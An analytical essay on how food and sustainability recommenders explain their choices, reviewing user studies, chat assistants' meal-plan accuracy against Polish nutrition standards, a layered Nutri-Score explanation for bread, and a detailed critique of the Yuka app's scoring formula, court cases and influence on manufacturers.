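### Reasons that change choices

Starke and colleagues showed 502 Americans three pairs of recipes, one pair each for the first course, second course and dessert. One recipe in each pair came from an algorithm that selected for health and the other from one that selected for popularity. Participants could choose either recipe or neither.

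| Text under the recipes | Healthy recipe chosen |
|---|---|
| None | 38.1% |
| A separate justification for each recipe | 43.0% |
| A comparison of the two | 51.1% |

Only the comparison made a statistically significant difference. In a second study, 504 people chose from each pair twice, first without a comparison and then with one. The comparisons moved people towards healthier first courses but had no overall effect on second courses or desserts. Comparing the health benefits of two desserts made people less likely to choose the healthy one.

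An increase of 13 percentage points is a lot for an explanation of a sentence or two. But these explanations are arguments for a choice, and Starke and colleagues name persuasion as their main aim. In their example, a seafood risotto has more protein than a chickpea soup. In one version, the software adds that protein reduces hunger, which could help with the user's weight. In another, it adds that too much protein can cause constipation and dehydration. Both statements come from a set of about 150 facts that the researchers took from government publications, academic studies and "commonsense knowledge". A user who sees only one version reads about either the benefit or the risk, and can't tell which kind of source the statement came from. In a third version, the software recommends the risotto for losing weight because it has fewer calories, although the system selected the soup as the healthy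 recipe.

Only one of the eight types of comparison referred to a published criterion. It stated that the soup was healthier according to the FSA score, the recipe score derived from British traffic-light food labels, and reminded users that they valued a healthy lifestyle. It had practically no effect in the first study but worked for first courses in the second. Most participants had presumably never heard of the FSA score, and the text didn't explain why they should care about it.

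Labels had less effect in *The Interplay between Food Knowledge, Nudges, and Preference Elicitation Methods*, a study by El Majjodi, Starke and colleagues. They recruited 360 people and analysed the results of 306, excluding those who had paid too little attention. Each person chose one recipe from a personalised list of ten. On the FSA score, where lower is healthier, the chosen recipes averaged 7.17 with traffic lights, 7.70 with a full nutrition table and 7.64 with no label. The differences weren't quite significant (p = 0.055).

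How the system learned people's preferences made a larger difference. Some participants answered questions about their weight, goals, sleep and cooking experience, and the recipes they chose averaged 7.14. Others picked a recipe they liked from a random selection, and the recipes they went on to choose averaged 7.85 (p = 0.004). El Majjodi and colleagues suggest that the questions may have made people reflect. But the system also used the answers in rules that favoured, for example, less fat for heavier users, so these participants may have had healthier recipes to choose from.

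The paper's table of these rules assigns more calories to people who want to lose weight and fewer to people who want to gain it, which is presumably a misprint. But if the software had the same mistake, nobody could have noticed it from the traffic lights, because they describe the recipe and not the rule that selected it.

Traffic-light labels also made people less satisfied with their choice on average, particularly those who thought they knew little about food, even though simple labels are supposed to help this group.

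### Reasons that people like

Other studies mainly asked participants what they thought of the explanations. In *Enriching Recommender Systems Results with Data about Sustainability and Ethical Standards* (Geninatti Cossatin, Mauro and Ardissono, 2023), 72 people chose jumpers and cardigans from three online catalogues of 30 items each. One catalogue contained no ethical information. The second showed an overall score for each brand and sorted the items by it. The third showed four lists side by side, one sorted by the overall score and the others by separate ratings for workers, the environment and animals. The ratings came from Good On You, a service that assesses fashion brands.

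Participants rated from 1 to 5 how easy it was to understand why some products were good and others weren't. The averages were 3.54 without ratings, 4.01 with the overall score and 3.97 with the four lists. Confidence in using the catalogue rose from 3.75 without ratings to 3.92 with the overall score and 4.10 with the four lists. Participants also thought the information had influenced their choices.

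Their choices give little support for this. Random picks from the 30 sorted items would have had an average position of 15.5, and the actual averages were 16.44 with the overall score and 14.89 with the four lists. Individual participants may still have used the ratings, since choices from opposite ends of the list cancel out in an average, but as a group they didn't choose noticeably better brands. The answers about understanding are also hard to interpret, because people gave 3.54 to a catalogue that offered no ethical information to understand. They were probably thinking partly of style or price.

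The overall score was the average of a brand's ratings for the environment, animals and workers, so a brand with 5, 3 and 1 would get the same 3 as a brand with 3 for everything. Participants mostly agreed that the texts about sustainability and ethics were useful, but Geninatti Cossatin and colleagues didn't test whether anyone understood how the score worked or would have accepted it.

Tran, Polat-Erdeniz and colleagues (2024), in *Less is More*, studied messages that encourage people to buy less or to buy something more sustainable. They wrote six messages each for books, food and cars, using the psychologist Robert Cialdini's six principles of persuasion. The 158 participants, mostly students, ranked the messages for one type of product from 1 (worst) to 6 (best), once for how convincing they were and once for how well they raised awareness of sustainability. The participants did not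 buy or choose any products.

Appeals to authority did best overall. The food message of this type averaged 4.52 for persuasiveness, against 2.80 for a message about what most other customers had done. The authority message attributed its advice to "reliable information from nutritionists" without naming a nutritionist or a study. Unnamed experts evidently convince many people, so companies have little incentive to identify a specific one. For books, the most persuasive message offered a reward rather than an explanation, in the form of a 25% voucher for customers who removed an overlapping title from their basket.

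In *Evaluation of the User-centric Explanation Strategies for Interactive Recommenders*, Buzcu, Kuru and colleagues asked 80 people to rate explanations of recommended recipes. Each person saw three recipes, with three explanations for each. Participants gave lower ratings to explanations that compared the recipe with another than to those that described only the recommended one, and found the comparisons too detailed and harder to understand.

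Starke and colleagues recorded which recipe people chose, whereas Buzcu and colleagues asked how good the explanations were, so their results may not conflict even though they look opposite. People may be influenced by comparisons they don't enjoy reading. The comparisons also had different uses, since Starke's participants had to decide between the two recipes, while Buzcu's participants read about a rejected recipe that they might not have cared about.

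Buzcu and colleagues also asked participants whether the explanations were sufficient for an informed decision about health, and the simplest kind did best. Yet the health score in one of their recommenders gave all nutrients equal weight and treated more calories as better, up to the user's daily energy needs. A participant could feel well informed without knowing this, and might have objected if they had found out.

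The five studies measured the following:

| Study | Choice | Understanding | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starke and colleagues | Yes, between two recipes | No | No |
| El Majjodi and colleagues | Yes, from ten recipes | No | No |
| Geninatti Cossatin and colleagues | Yes, from 30 garments | Participants' own opinion | Only general trust in online shopping, beforehand |
| Tran and colleagues | No | No | No |
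| Buzcu and colleagues | A favourite among three recipes | Participants' own opinion | No |

None of these experiments tested whether people understood why the criteria were the right ones. If an app explained that salt counts because it affects blood pressure and named the people who decided this, we don't know from these experiments whether users would read the explanation, understand it or change their minds.

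### Why higher trust is no success

Even if a study found that an explanation raised users' trust, this would not show that the explanation was good. Hulstijn and colleagues want researchers to measure trust and transparency separately. They call a system transparent when users correctly understand its purpose, current state and way of working. An app that users think is neutral, but that favours certain bakeries, isn't transparent however much they trust it.

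Hulstijn and colleagues list several ways to test for such a match, including asking users to predict what the system will do, draw a diagram of how it works or find a mistake in an explanation. These tests are more demanding than asking users whether they understood, because users can give a wrong answer.

They also adapt a model in which a good explanation leads to *appropriate* trust. Some users start out trusting a system too much, and for them an explanation succeeds if it lowers their trust. Researchers could test this by giving the same kind of explanation for two apps, one with a sound health formula and one with an arbitrary one. The table shows two possible results, with invented numbers for the share of users who trust each app.

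| | Sound formula | Arbitrary formula |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50% | 50% |
| Explanation that only persuades | 70% | 70% |
| Explanation that informs | 70% | 30% |

A study of only the sound app would give the same result for both explanations, but the company behind the arbitrary app would have good reason to prefer the first explanation.

*Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (Halimeh, Jannach and Müller, 2026) cites findings that people can find a system transparent and trustworthy without reading its explanations, as long as they know that explanations are available. A link to a method page could therefore reassure users who never open it.

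The experiments by Halimeh and colleagues illustrate the difference between informing and persuading. In them, 529 people chose either an instant coffee or a hotel from recommendations that matched their stated preferences. A language model wrote a reason for each recommendation. Some participants read only how the product matched their preferences, and others also got plain information about its sustainability. For two other groups, the model presented the same information more persuasively, either by framing it or by adding a statement about what other people do (a social norm).

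Plain information improved people's opinion of the explanations but barely changed their choices. The share of sustainable choices rose to 69% with framing and to 67% with the social norm. If the only goal is greener purchases, it is reasonable to present facts in these ways, provided the facts are right and the statement about other people is true. But the same techniques would presumably promote hotels just as well if the green score were badly designed, and users can't learn from other guests' choices how sustainable a hotel is.

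Hulstijn and colleagues acknowledge that explainable recommenders offer many opportunities for manipulation. They suggest letting users compare a system's stated purpose with its behaviour, for instance by changing a request and seeing how the recommendation changes. If someone asks for a hamburger and the system suggests something else, it should always explain why.

### Chat assistants

A general chat assistant like ChatGPT doesn't have an ethical agenda in the strict sense, because its makers haven't promised that it will serve health or the environment. The user introduces the value by asking for a "healthy" dinner or a "sustainable" detergent. If the user doesn't specify criteria, the assistant has to apply ones that nobody has stated.

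The criteria can differ between assistants. In *Dietary guidance for pregnant women using DeepSeek-R1 and ChatGPT-4.0*, DeepSeek's plans emphasised flavour and variety more, while ChatGPT's were particularly strict about cholesterol. A dietitian could defend either emphasis, but a user who consults only one assistant won't know there was a choice. Answers can also change over time. *ChatGPT‐4o for Weight Management* found significant inconsistencies when researchers repeated the same prompts, and menus that often exceeded the recommended limits for saturated fat.

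In *An Analysis of the Nutritional Value of Diets*, Dobrowolski (2026) compared such advice with national standards. In May 2026, he used free accounts to ask ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot for 35-day meal plans in Polish, at 2,000, 2,500 and 3,000 kcal a day. The prompt required the plans to comply with Polish dietary guidelines and nutrition standards. He then analysed the plans with the Polish public health institute's dietary software.

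All the plans contained too little food. On average, they fell short of the requested energy by 284 to 546 kcal a day, depending on the assistant and the target. The proportion of fat shows why the choice of criterion matters:

| | Energy from fat |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT's plans | 21.8% |
| Copilot's plans | 26.1% |
| Gemini's plans | 28.1% |
| Polish standard | 30–40% |
| WHO range cited by Dobrowolski | 15–30% |

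All three assistants met the international standard but failed the Polish one, which the prompt had named, so they were wrong here. If a user had asked only for a "healthy" diet, no one could say whether the assistants had passed. Newer or more expensive models may well add up the calories correctly, but better arithmetic won't determine which of the two ranges to use.

Other studies are more favourable. *Artificial intelligence diet plans underestimate nutrient intake compared to dietitians in adolescents* cites a systematic review in which most studies found ChatGPT's meal planning satisfactory overall, and sometimes as good as or better than a dietitian's. Planning meals for people who are ill is harder. *Applications of artificial intelligence in personalized nutrition interventions* describes a test by Ponzo and colleagues in which ChatGPT's plans agreed with clinical guidelines in 55.5%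 of cases for sarcopenia, a loss of muscle, and 73.3% for fatty liver disease. Its advice for patients with several conditions was sometimes contradictory.

Comparable tests of "sustainable" shopping advice are harder to find. Dobrowolski's prompt also asked for an environmentally friendly diet, but this part of his project covers only nutrition. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026) considers language models useful for factual questions about sustainability, but warns that people can manipulate the models' outputs and that users should evaluate the recommendations critically. A test would also need an agreed standard, and the disputes over beef show how hard it would be to choose one.

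Asking the assistant for its criteria helps only to a degree. Buzcu and colleagues point out that when a system generates explanations separately from its recommendations, the explanations may not reflect how it chose what to recommend. A chat assistant can produce a plausible reason for almost any detergent, and mentioning packaging doesn't prove that packaging affected its choice. The user can test this by describing the same detergents again with their packaging swapped. If the assistant still recommends the same brand, packaging probably wasn't the reason.

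The assistant in *An LLM-RAG Approach for Healthy Eating Index-Informed Personalized Food Recommendations* (2026) uses a published American index of diet quality as its criterion. It justifies its suggestions by their effect on components of the index, such as adding whole grains or reducing sodium. In a simulation with dietary data from 2,416 people, the advice raised their scores on the index, as one would hope from a system designed to do so, but nobody actually followed the advice. The certain benefit for users is that they can look up the index and disagree with it.

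More fluent language is less valuable. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) added two language models to a rule-based chatbot that commented on people's food diaries, one to rephrase its messages and another to offer nutritional counselling. In real use, these features had little or no effect on any of the measured outcomes.

### A layered explanation for one loaf

Few people want to read a method page in a supermarket, so makers can explain in layers. A one-line explanation leads to a page about the method, which leads to the sources.

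Suppose an app ranks bread by Nutri-Score and suggests a wholemeal loaf to a user who has picked a white one. In this invented but realistic example, neither loaf gets any points for sugars or saturated fat.

| Per 100 g | Wholemeal | Points | White | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 950 kJ | 2 | 1,050 kJ | 3 |
| Salt | 0.9 g | 4 | 1.3 g | 6 |
| Protein | 10 g | −4 | 9 g | −3 |
| Fibre | 7 g | −4 | 2.8 g | 0 |
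| Score | | −2 (A) | | 6 (C) |

"Less salt than the loaf you picked" would be true, but salt accounts for only 2 of the 8 points between the loaves, and fibre for 4. Even with as little salt as the wholemeal loaf, the white one would still get a C. An honest first line therefore gives the reason that made the most difference:

> Mainly for its fibre: 7 g per 100 g, against 2.8 g in the loaf you picked.

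The method page explains the system and the agenda:

> We sort the bread in stock at your shop by Nutri-Score, which we calculate from the information on the packet. This loaf gets an A and the one you picked gets a C. Half of the difference comes from fibre, a quarter from salt and the rest from energy and protein. Fibre counts because diets rich in it lower the risk of heart disease, and salt counts because too much raises blood pressure. We don't consider additives or how much bread you eat. Bakeries can't pay for a higher ranking.

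The last layer lists where each part comes from and who endorses it. *FAM-Bench* (2026), a test of dietary reasoning for 13 health conditions, has a useful model for this, since its knowledge base records the source of every list of foods and every limit. For the loaf, the list could look like this:

| Part | Source | Who endorses it |
|---|---|---|
| Points and cut-offs | The revised Nutri-Score rules | The scientific committee of the seven countries that use the label |
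| Nutrition figures | The packet, with the date of the last check | The bakery |
| Using Nutri-Score to rank bread | The app's makers | Their dietitian, by name |
| Leaving out additives | The app's makers, with a link to researchers who disagree | The same dietitian |

Without the last two rows, users could easily think that seven countries had endorsed the whole ranking.

The makers could test the first line, "less salt than the loaf you picked", by asking users to predict the app's next recommendation. Suppose the shop also sells a white loaf with 0.5 g of salt and otherwise the same figures as the first. It scores 2, a B, so the wholemeal loaf still ranks higher. Someone who had read the line would probably expect the new loaf to come first.

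## Yuka: the questions put to one health score

In 2020, Karpati and colleagues applied their explanation chain to Yuka, an app that scans food barcodes and rates products from 0 to 100. The app did badly. Yuka's *Press Kit* (2026) reports growth from 10 million users in May 2019 to 85 million in July 2026, with the United States now its largest market. The company has also explained more of its method and had to defend it in court against French ham producers. It now answers several of the questions from 2020 fairly well, but still not the one about its weights.

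### How one additive can cost 51 points

Yuka promises to show shoppers how a product affects their health. Yuka's *How are food products rated?* lists three criteria:

- Nutritional quality, 60%. Yuka converts a food's Nutri-Score into its own points, using a published table.
- Additives, 30%. Yuka gives each additive a risk level: none (green), limited (yellow), moderate (orange) or high (red).
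- Organic certification, 10%. This is a bonus, so lentils without an organic label can't score above 90.

Yuka also applies a cap. A product with a red additive can't score more than 49, however good the rest of it is. The company acknowledges that additives can then count for more than 30%, and the formula shows how much more. Suppose a red additive costs a product all 30 of its additive points, as a ham producer later complained in court. A food with n points for nutrition and o points for organic certification would score n + o + 30 without the additive. With it, the food scores n + o or 49, whichever is lower. Four invented foods show the effect:

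| Food | Nutrition | Organic | Score without the additive | Score with it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organic, full marks | 60 | 10 | 100 | 49 | 51 |
| Conventional, full marks for nutrition | 60 | 0 | 90 | 49 | 41 |
| Conventional, fairly nutritious | 40 | 0 | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| Conventional, very sugary | 10 | 0 | 40 | 10 | 30 |

The same additive takes 51 points from the perfect organic food and 30 from the sugary one. The cap lowers the score only when nutrition and organic points add up to more than 49, so it penalises the foods that otherwise score highest. Someone who reads "additives: 30%" would hardly expect this difference.

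Preventing good nutrition from hiding a dangerous additive is a reasonable motive for a cap. But it justifies the cap only if the additive, in the amounts people eat, is dangerous enough to outweigh everything else about the food.

Yuka calls a food "good" from 50 points upwards, so the cap of 49 means that one red additive always keeps a product out of the better half of the scale. According to BeverageDaily's *Yuka drives reformulation but leaves brands in the dark*, Alpro's unsweetened oat milk gets 78 points ("excellent") and its unsweetened soya milk 49 ("poor"). A score of exactly 49 suggests that the cap determined the result. A shopper who sees only these scores would probably conclude that soya milk is much less nutritious than oat milk, although it usually contains more protein.

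### Who stands behind the numbers

Yuka now names a scientific team of three, which partly answers the question of who is behind the formula. Zoé Kerlo is a toxicologist, Gabriela Mourad Vicenssuto is a food and nutrition engineer, and Florine Seidel has a PhD in biomedical sciences with research on obesity and metabolic disease. Their training is relevant to rating additives. But in its press kit, Yuka doesn't credit any of them with setting the weights, which are the same 60, 30 and 10 that Karpati and colleagues criticised. The three founders came from consulting, web development and purchasing for banks and insurers.

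Yuka explains many smaller matters in its help pages. *Food analysis*, an index of these pages, lists 32 questions, including why all butters get poor ratings and which additives have moved to a different risk level, but it does not include the question of why nutrition should count for twice as much as additives.

Yuka cites the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) and independent studies as grounds for trust. It adds that IARC, part of the World Health Organization, supports Nutri-Score. That support, like the French authorities' approval of the label, covers only the Nutri-Score part of Yuka's formula.

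Even the nutritional part of Yuka's score goes beyond what Nutri-Score's researchers claim for their label. Galan, Kesse-Guyot and colleagues (2022), in *Logo nutritionnel Nutri-Score*, explain that the label helps shoppers compare foods and isn't meant to describe a food's absolute health value. Yuka converts the label into points and the total score into a verdict from "excellent" to "bad", which is much closer to an absolute judgement. The company could reply that it also compares foods, since it suggests better-rated alternatives to low-scoring products.

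Two of Galan's co-authors, Serge Hercberg and Mathilde Touvier, have since written a white paper with Yuka's co-founder Julie Chapon, published in French on 7 September 2026 and in English at the end of October. The white paper, *Nutri-Score and Yuka* (Chapon, Hercberg and Touvier, 2026), documents seven tactics the food industry has used against the label and the app. Delacroix (2026) summarises them in the *Journal de l'économie*: the industry has called Nutri-Score simplistic, promoted rival labels, paid for contrary studies, gone to court, mobilised trade federations, lobbied members of parliament to keep the label voluntary and shifted the debate to individual responsibility. The French food industry association, ANIA, says it favours a European framework but prefers a voluntary label.

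The white paper shows that two leading nutrition researchers regard Yuka as an ally. This is some evidence of the company's good faith, but not for the weights, and the white paper itself calls the app and the label "two very different tools". Yuka also has a commercial interest in Nutri-Score's reputation, since the label supplies most of the app's formula. Knowing that some critics have financial motives is useful, but it doesn't answer Karpati and colleagues, university researchers who asked where the numbers came from.

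Yuka's account of its funding is one of the clearest in the whole chain. In 2024 it earned about $7.17 million, or 97% of its revenue, from premium subscriptions, which start at $10 a year and add features such as searching without scanning. Books and calendars brought in another $138,000, and services $58,000. Yuka says it takes no money from brands, shows no advertising and doesn't sell user data, and it has published its balance sheet. Its dependence on subscribers still gives it some reason to keep them worried about what is in their food, but this is a weaker conflict of interest than commissions from manufacturers would be.

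A.B.C. Industrie, the ham producer that sued Yuka, alleged a different kind of conflict of interest. It said that at least one company that held shares in Yuka had an interest in plant-based meat substitutes, and it asked the court to make Yuka disclose this in any statement about the case. The judges rejected this request and the producer's other demands. The allegation proves little because it came from Yuka's opponent in court, but a full answer to the chain's questions about trust would list Yuka's shareholders as well as its revenues.

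### Which criticisms still hold

Compared with the position in 2020, the company has improved its answers on people and data more than on the formula itself:

| Criticism in 2020 | Position in late 2026 | Does it still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| No named people behind the method | A named scientific team, but no named author of the weights | Partly |
| The 60/30/10 weights are arbitrary | Same weights, no published derivation | Yes |
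| The app penalises additives that EU regulators don't consider harmful | It still does, and gives sources for each additive | Partly |
| Scientists dispute the health benefits of organic food | The bonus remains, with pesticides as the reason | Yes |
| Crowdsourced data contain errors and old recipes | Yuka's own database, with staff and automatic checks | Much less |
| No explanation of the suggested alternatives | Yuka names three factors, but not how it combines them | Partly |

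The organic bonus can outweigh a nutritional difference. Suppose a conventional muesli earns 50 points for nutrition and an organic one earns 42, and neither contains additives. The conventional muesli scores 80 and the organic one 82, so the less nutritious product gets the higher score. BeverageDaily reports that some nutritionists doubt the bonus because there is little evidence that organic food is more nutritious. That objection doesn't quite address Yuka's stated reason, which is that organic products avoid chemical pesticides. To justify the bonus, Yuka would need evidence that the residues in conventional food harm people, and that avoiding them is worth a sixth as much as everything Nutri-Score measures.

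The criticism of the data is much weaker now. Yuka started with Open Food Facts and now has its own database of about 4 million foods. Users still add products, but software runs fifteen checks on each entry, such as whether the calories match the fat, protein and carbohydrates. Twenty people verify information every day, and users can't edit the entries for the most frequently scanned products. Staff also regularly check these products for changes in composition, which addresses the problem of new recipes sold under old barcodes. Yuka itself reports an error rate below 0.1% for the most scanned products and below 1% overall.

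Yuka says its algorithm for suggesting alternatives considers a product's category, availability and rating. These factors are sensible, because a useful alternative has to be the same kind of product and be sold in shops. In 2020, however, "availability" was a fixed number for each product and didn't reflect what nearby shops had in stock. Yuka also offered alternatives only for foods that scored below 50, so nobody could use the suggestions to find the healthiest product in a category. The company still doesn't explain how it balances availability against rating, so a user can't tell whether the first suggestion is the highest-rated biscuit or the best-known one, which is the question in the chain's last step.

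### Dose and mixtures

Outside nutritionists have concentrated on how Yuka treats additives, and they disagree. Marks Purnode (2024), in *Healthy New You*, tested the app for the World Cancer Research Fund, a charity. Yuka gave a vegetable stock 9 points out of 100 and warned her about monosodium glutamate (MSG), a flavour enhancer. Her colleague Matt Lambert, a nutritionist, told her that a stock cube contains too little MSG to worry about and that many expert committees had found no risk at current levels of use. He pointed out that the app marks a product down for containing an additive, whether the amount is 0.01% or much more. He would rather people looked at saturated fat, sugar and salt.

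Lambert is right that Yuka ignores the dose, which is usually what matters most to a toxicologist. His reassurance about MSG is less convincing, because in 2017 EFSA set a daily limit for glutamates and estimated that some groups exceeded it. The stock also doesn't illustrate his point very well. By Yuka's formula, only 30 of the 91 points it lost were for MSG. Most of the others were for nutrition, presumably because of salt, which is one of the things he wants people to look at.

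Marks Purnode found the same gap in the app's explanation of an oat milk that scored 48. The milk contained dipotassium phosphate, and the app warned of health risks from over-consumption without saying how much is too much or how much was in the carton. Yuka could add the threshold, but it can't add the amount in the carton because manufacturers don't have to print the quantity of an additive. It could also reserve the cap for additives that are a concern even in tiny amounts.

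Federica Amati of Imperial College London has nearly the opposite complaint, telling BeverageDaily that looking at each additive separately misses their combined effect. She cited a study in which mixtures of additives raised the risk of diabetes although the individual additives did not. She would also like a score to account for "hyperpalatability", combinations of fat, sugar and salt that lead people to eat past feeling full. Amati is head of nutrition at Zoe, which has a competing scale for processed food, so she has an interest in the comparison, but her objection is reasonable. If she is right, Yuka may be too lenient towards a biscuit with six yellow additives and too harsh on a soya milk with one red one.

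Yuka concedes that its method isn't perfect, but argues that the app leads people to eat less heavily processed food, which most nutritionists would welcome. The app could have this effect even if many individual scores are wrong, so the argument doesn't show that a shopper can rely on the scores to choose the better of two products.

### The ham that scored nine

A.B.C. Industrie makes a cooked ham called Noixfine. Yuka gave it 9 out of 100 and the verdict "bad", rated its preservative, sodium nitrite, as high-risk, and invited users to sign a petition for a ban on added nitrites. A.B.C. Industrie sued Yuka over lost sales and damage to its reputation. The appeal judgment, Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2022), sets out both sides' arguments.

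Both sides had some scientific support. Nitrites protect ham against the bacterium that causes botulism, and health authorities recommend them for that purpose. But some ingested nitrite forms nitroso compounds in the gut, and these can cause cancer. EFSA considered this a minor concern at the permitted levels. In July 2022, the French food safety agency, ANSES, described the compounds as genotoxic and carcinogenic and recommended limiting added nitrites.

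The cap did not affect the ham's rating. If Yuka simply adds the points for each criterion, the ham got 9 of the 60 points for nutrition and none for additives or organic certification. Without the nitrite, it would have scored 39, which is still "poor".

On 13 September 2021 the commercial court in Aix-en-Provence found that Yuka had engaged in unfair and misleading commercial practices and in disparagement, and awarded A.B.C. €25,000 in damages. It also ordered Yuka to remove the link between its petition and A.B.C.'s ham, delete the terms "high risk", "carcinogenic" and "genotoxic", and display ANSES's advice on nitrites and botulism, with a penalty of €1,000 for each day of delay.

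Both companies appealed. A.B.C. now asked for more than €1.25 million and a ban on deducting points from its ham because of nitrite. Granting the ban would have required the judges to rewrite part of the formula. On 8 December 2022 the appeal court completely overturned the first judgment, rejected all of A.B.C.'s claims and ordered it to pay €20,000 towards Yuka's legal costs.

The appeal court accepted that consumer law applied to the app, because telling shoppers about the qualities of a product on sale is directly connected with selling it and so counts as a commercial practice. The ruling is clearer about rating apps than the EU directive on unfair practices, but it comes from one national court and predates the new rules on green claims. The judges also accepted that a score of 9 would put people off buying the ham. They still had to decide whether Yuka had acted with proper professional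 care.

They decided that it had, mainly because of what it had disclosed. The app explained its criteria, and nothing suggested that Yuka had departed from them to disadvantage this ham. Users could judge for themselves whether the method was relevant and reliable, and the page on sodium nitrite gave the reasons for the warning and cited the scientific sources. Yuka didn't have to mention that nitrites are legal and prevent botulism, because it had never denied either.

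French disparagement law allows damaging statements about a product if they concern a matter of general interest, have a sufficient factual basis and are reasonably measured. The court found that the score met all three conditions. It added that a phrase such as "high risk" could be excessive only if Yuka claimed official, recognised scientific authority. The company instead presented itself as informing consumers and campaigning for a cause.

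This is slightly awkward for Yuka, which benefits in court from being an activist with an opinion, while many of its users probably treat the score as a scientific result. The company encourages them to do so by mentioning on its method page that a WHO agency supports Nutri-Score. Users would understand the score more accurately if the app placed a sentence like the court's beside it: "This is our judgement, based on these sources, and no public authority has approved the total."

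The judges found only that the studies on nitrites were numerous and detailed enough for Yuka to publish the warning, and noted that other scientists dispute them. They declined to decide how large the risks of nitrites are or whether the benefits outweigh them, and they did not have to decide whether additives deserve 30 points. Yuka can therefore cite the judgment as proof that it was entitled to publish its score, but not as proof that the score is right. The French senators' idea of certifying such apps would have asked a public body to judge whether the score is right.

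### Two more lawsuits

The other two cases had the same outcome. According to Yuka, the French federation of processed-meat producers and two companies owned by its vice-president sued between January and June 2021. They claimed a total of €1.4 million, when Yuka's net profit was €18,000. The company calls these lawsuits an attempt to silence it. The commercial courts ordered Yuka to pay a total of €95,000. After appeals in Paris, Aix-en-Provence and Limoges, the three plaintiffs had to pay Yuka €100,000.

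Vogel & Vogel's law firm newsletter, *la lettre cdc* (2023), reports that the plaintiff in the Limoges case, decided on 13 April 2023, accused Yuka of leaving out important information. The court replied that an app has to keep its first screen readable, so it can give a summary there if obvious links lead users to the details, the sources and the health authorities' opinions. The ruling gives legal support for explaining a score in layers, at least where users can find the deeper layers.

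The Limoges judges also took into account that nitrites affected only one of three criteria and that Yuka had told users how much each criterion counted. But they did not accept the company's campaign for better food as a defence. Yuka sells information to consumers, so the ban on unfair commercial practices applies to it whatever its philosophy. An app that cited invented studies would presumably have lost, even if its cause was good.

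### What manufacturers changed

Yuka says it aims not only to inform shoppers but also to push manufacturers to improve their products. This second aim may help explain the cap. A company that wants manufacturers to remove a disputed additive has a reason to penalize it heavily, while one that wanted only to inform people might treat it as a small uncertainty.

Manufacturers seem to pay attention. In a survey of more than 20,000 American users that Yuka ran in April 2024, 94% said they put back products with a red rating. Since November 2024, users have also been able to send a ready-made complaint to any brand that uses a high-risk additive, and they had sent over 1.5 million by February 2026. The app fills in the address and the text, so the high number is probably due more to how easy it is to complain than to how strongly people feel.

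Several of the reported effects on recipes come from Yuka itself:

| Reported change | Where the claim comes from | Better scores? | Better food? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermarché, a French supermarket chain, changed 900 recipes and removed 142 additives | Yuka | Yes | Depends on the additives and what replaced them |
| High-risk additives per product fell by 13% in France from 2019 to 2025 | Yuka's database | Yes | Probably a little |
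| They fell by 58% in breakfast cereals and 48% in prepared meals | Yuka's database | Yes | Unknown without data on sugar and salt |
| Chobani removed dipotassium phosphate from its oat milk | BeverageDaily | Yes | Probably, for people who get too much phosphate |
| Suppliers sell yeast products to replace MSG | BeverageDaily | Yes | Little reason to think so |

The 13% is an average over more than a million products, but it doesn't show how much of the fall Yuka caused. BeverageDaily notes that shoppers have become warier of ultra-processed food in general, and Yuka's American manager accepts that the company can't take all the credit. The mix of products in the database may also have changed, since Yuka adds about 3,500 a day. The company's other figure, from a survey by the polling institute IFOP, is that 78% of French food manufacturers take its score into account when they develop recipes.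 This measures influence, but a manufacturer can take the score into account and still change nothing, or change the wrong thing.

None of these figures concerns sugar, salt or fibre, although nutrition makes up 60% of the score. The formula may be part of the reason. For example, a soup with 40 points for nutrition and a red additive scores 40. If the manufacturer improves the nutrition as far as possible but keeps the additive, the score rises only to 49. If the manufacturer removes the additive and leaves the salt and fat alone, the score rises to 70 and the verdict changes from "poor" to "good". A manufacturer that wants a quick improvement will therefore start with the additive, and may well change nothing else. According to BeverageDaily, companies worried about their rating often give priority to additives.

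The removal of phosphates is the best case that this makes food better. EFSA reviewed phosphates in 2019 and concluded that infants and children exceed the acceptable daily intake even at average consumption. An oat milk without added phosphate therefore helps a little with a problem that a public agency has identified. Yuka also claims credit for the removal of calcium phosphate from a vegan version of Boursin cheese. That change is harder to judge, because calcium phosphate also supplies calcium, which people who avoid dairy may need.

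Swapping MSG for yeast extract looks much more like a change that improves only the score. BeverageDaily reports that Angel Yeast, a large Chinese supplier, promotes a yeast product as a natural substitute. Yeast extract tastes savoury largely because it contains glutamate, as MSG does. EU law treats it as an ingredient, not an additive, so a score that counts additives will normally miss it. The soup from the example could go from 40 to 70 points and still contain glutamate. Lambert believes MSG is harmless, in which case the old recipe didn't deserve the penalty. If glutamate is harmful, the new recipe deserves a better score only if it contains much less of it.

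Karpati and colleagues feared this kind of result when they wrote about manufacturers adapting to distorted standards, and it is common when a measure becomes a target. Yuka refuses to advise manufacturers, which protects its independence, but it makes such adaptation easier by giving them a free tool that calculates the score of a planned recipe. They can try one substitution after another until the score passes 50. The tool is fair to producers, who can see in advance how the app will score their products. Yuka could reduce the harm by checking which ingredients replace the additives that disappear from its database and publishing the results along with the falling additive counts.

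### "No colourings, no preservatives"

In the latest dispute, on 3 November 2026, Yuka and the French consumer association Que Choisir Ensemble accused major brands of "additive washing", by which they mean advertising on the packet that a product is free of one additive or group of additives when it contains others. They named 20 ultra-processed products, asked the brands to withdraw the claims and called on the French consumer protection authority to investigate.

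Yuka's *Additive washing* (2026) gives the example of Ker Cadélac madeleines. They are truthfully labelled as free of colourings and preservatives, but they contain six other additives, four of which Yuka considers risky. Yuka says all 20 products examined contain at least one additive it rates as high-risk. Mon Guide Finance's *Sans conservateur, Yuka et Que Choisir dénoncent l’additive washing* (2026) puts the number at 19. Yuka and Que Choisir chose the products themselves, so neither number measures how common such labelling is.

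The complaint depends on whether true statements can mislead, and there is decent evidence that these do. Yuka cites a 2018 experiment in which 473 people judged four products, with or without a claim that some additives were absent. Those who saw the claim inferred that other additives were absent too. They also judged the fat and calorie content more favourably, though the claim didn't mention either. The effect was twice as strong for crisps and sausages, the two least healthy products, as for yoghurt and soya milk.

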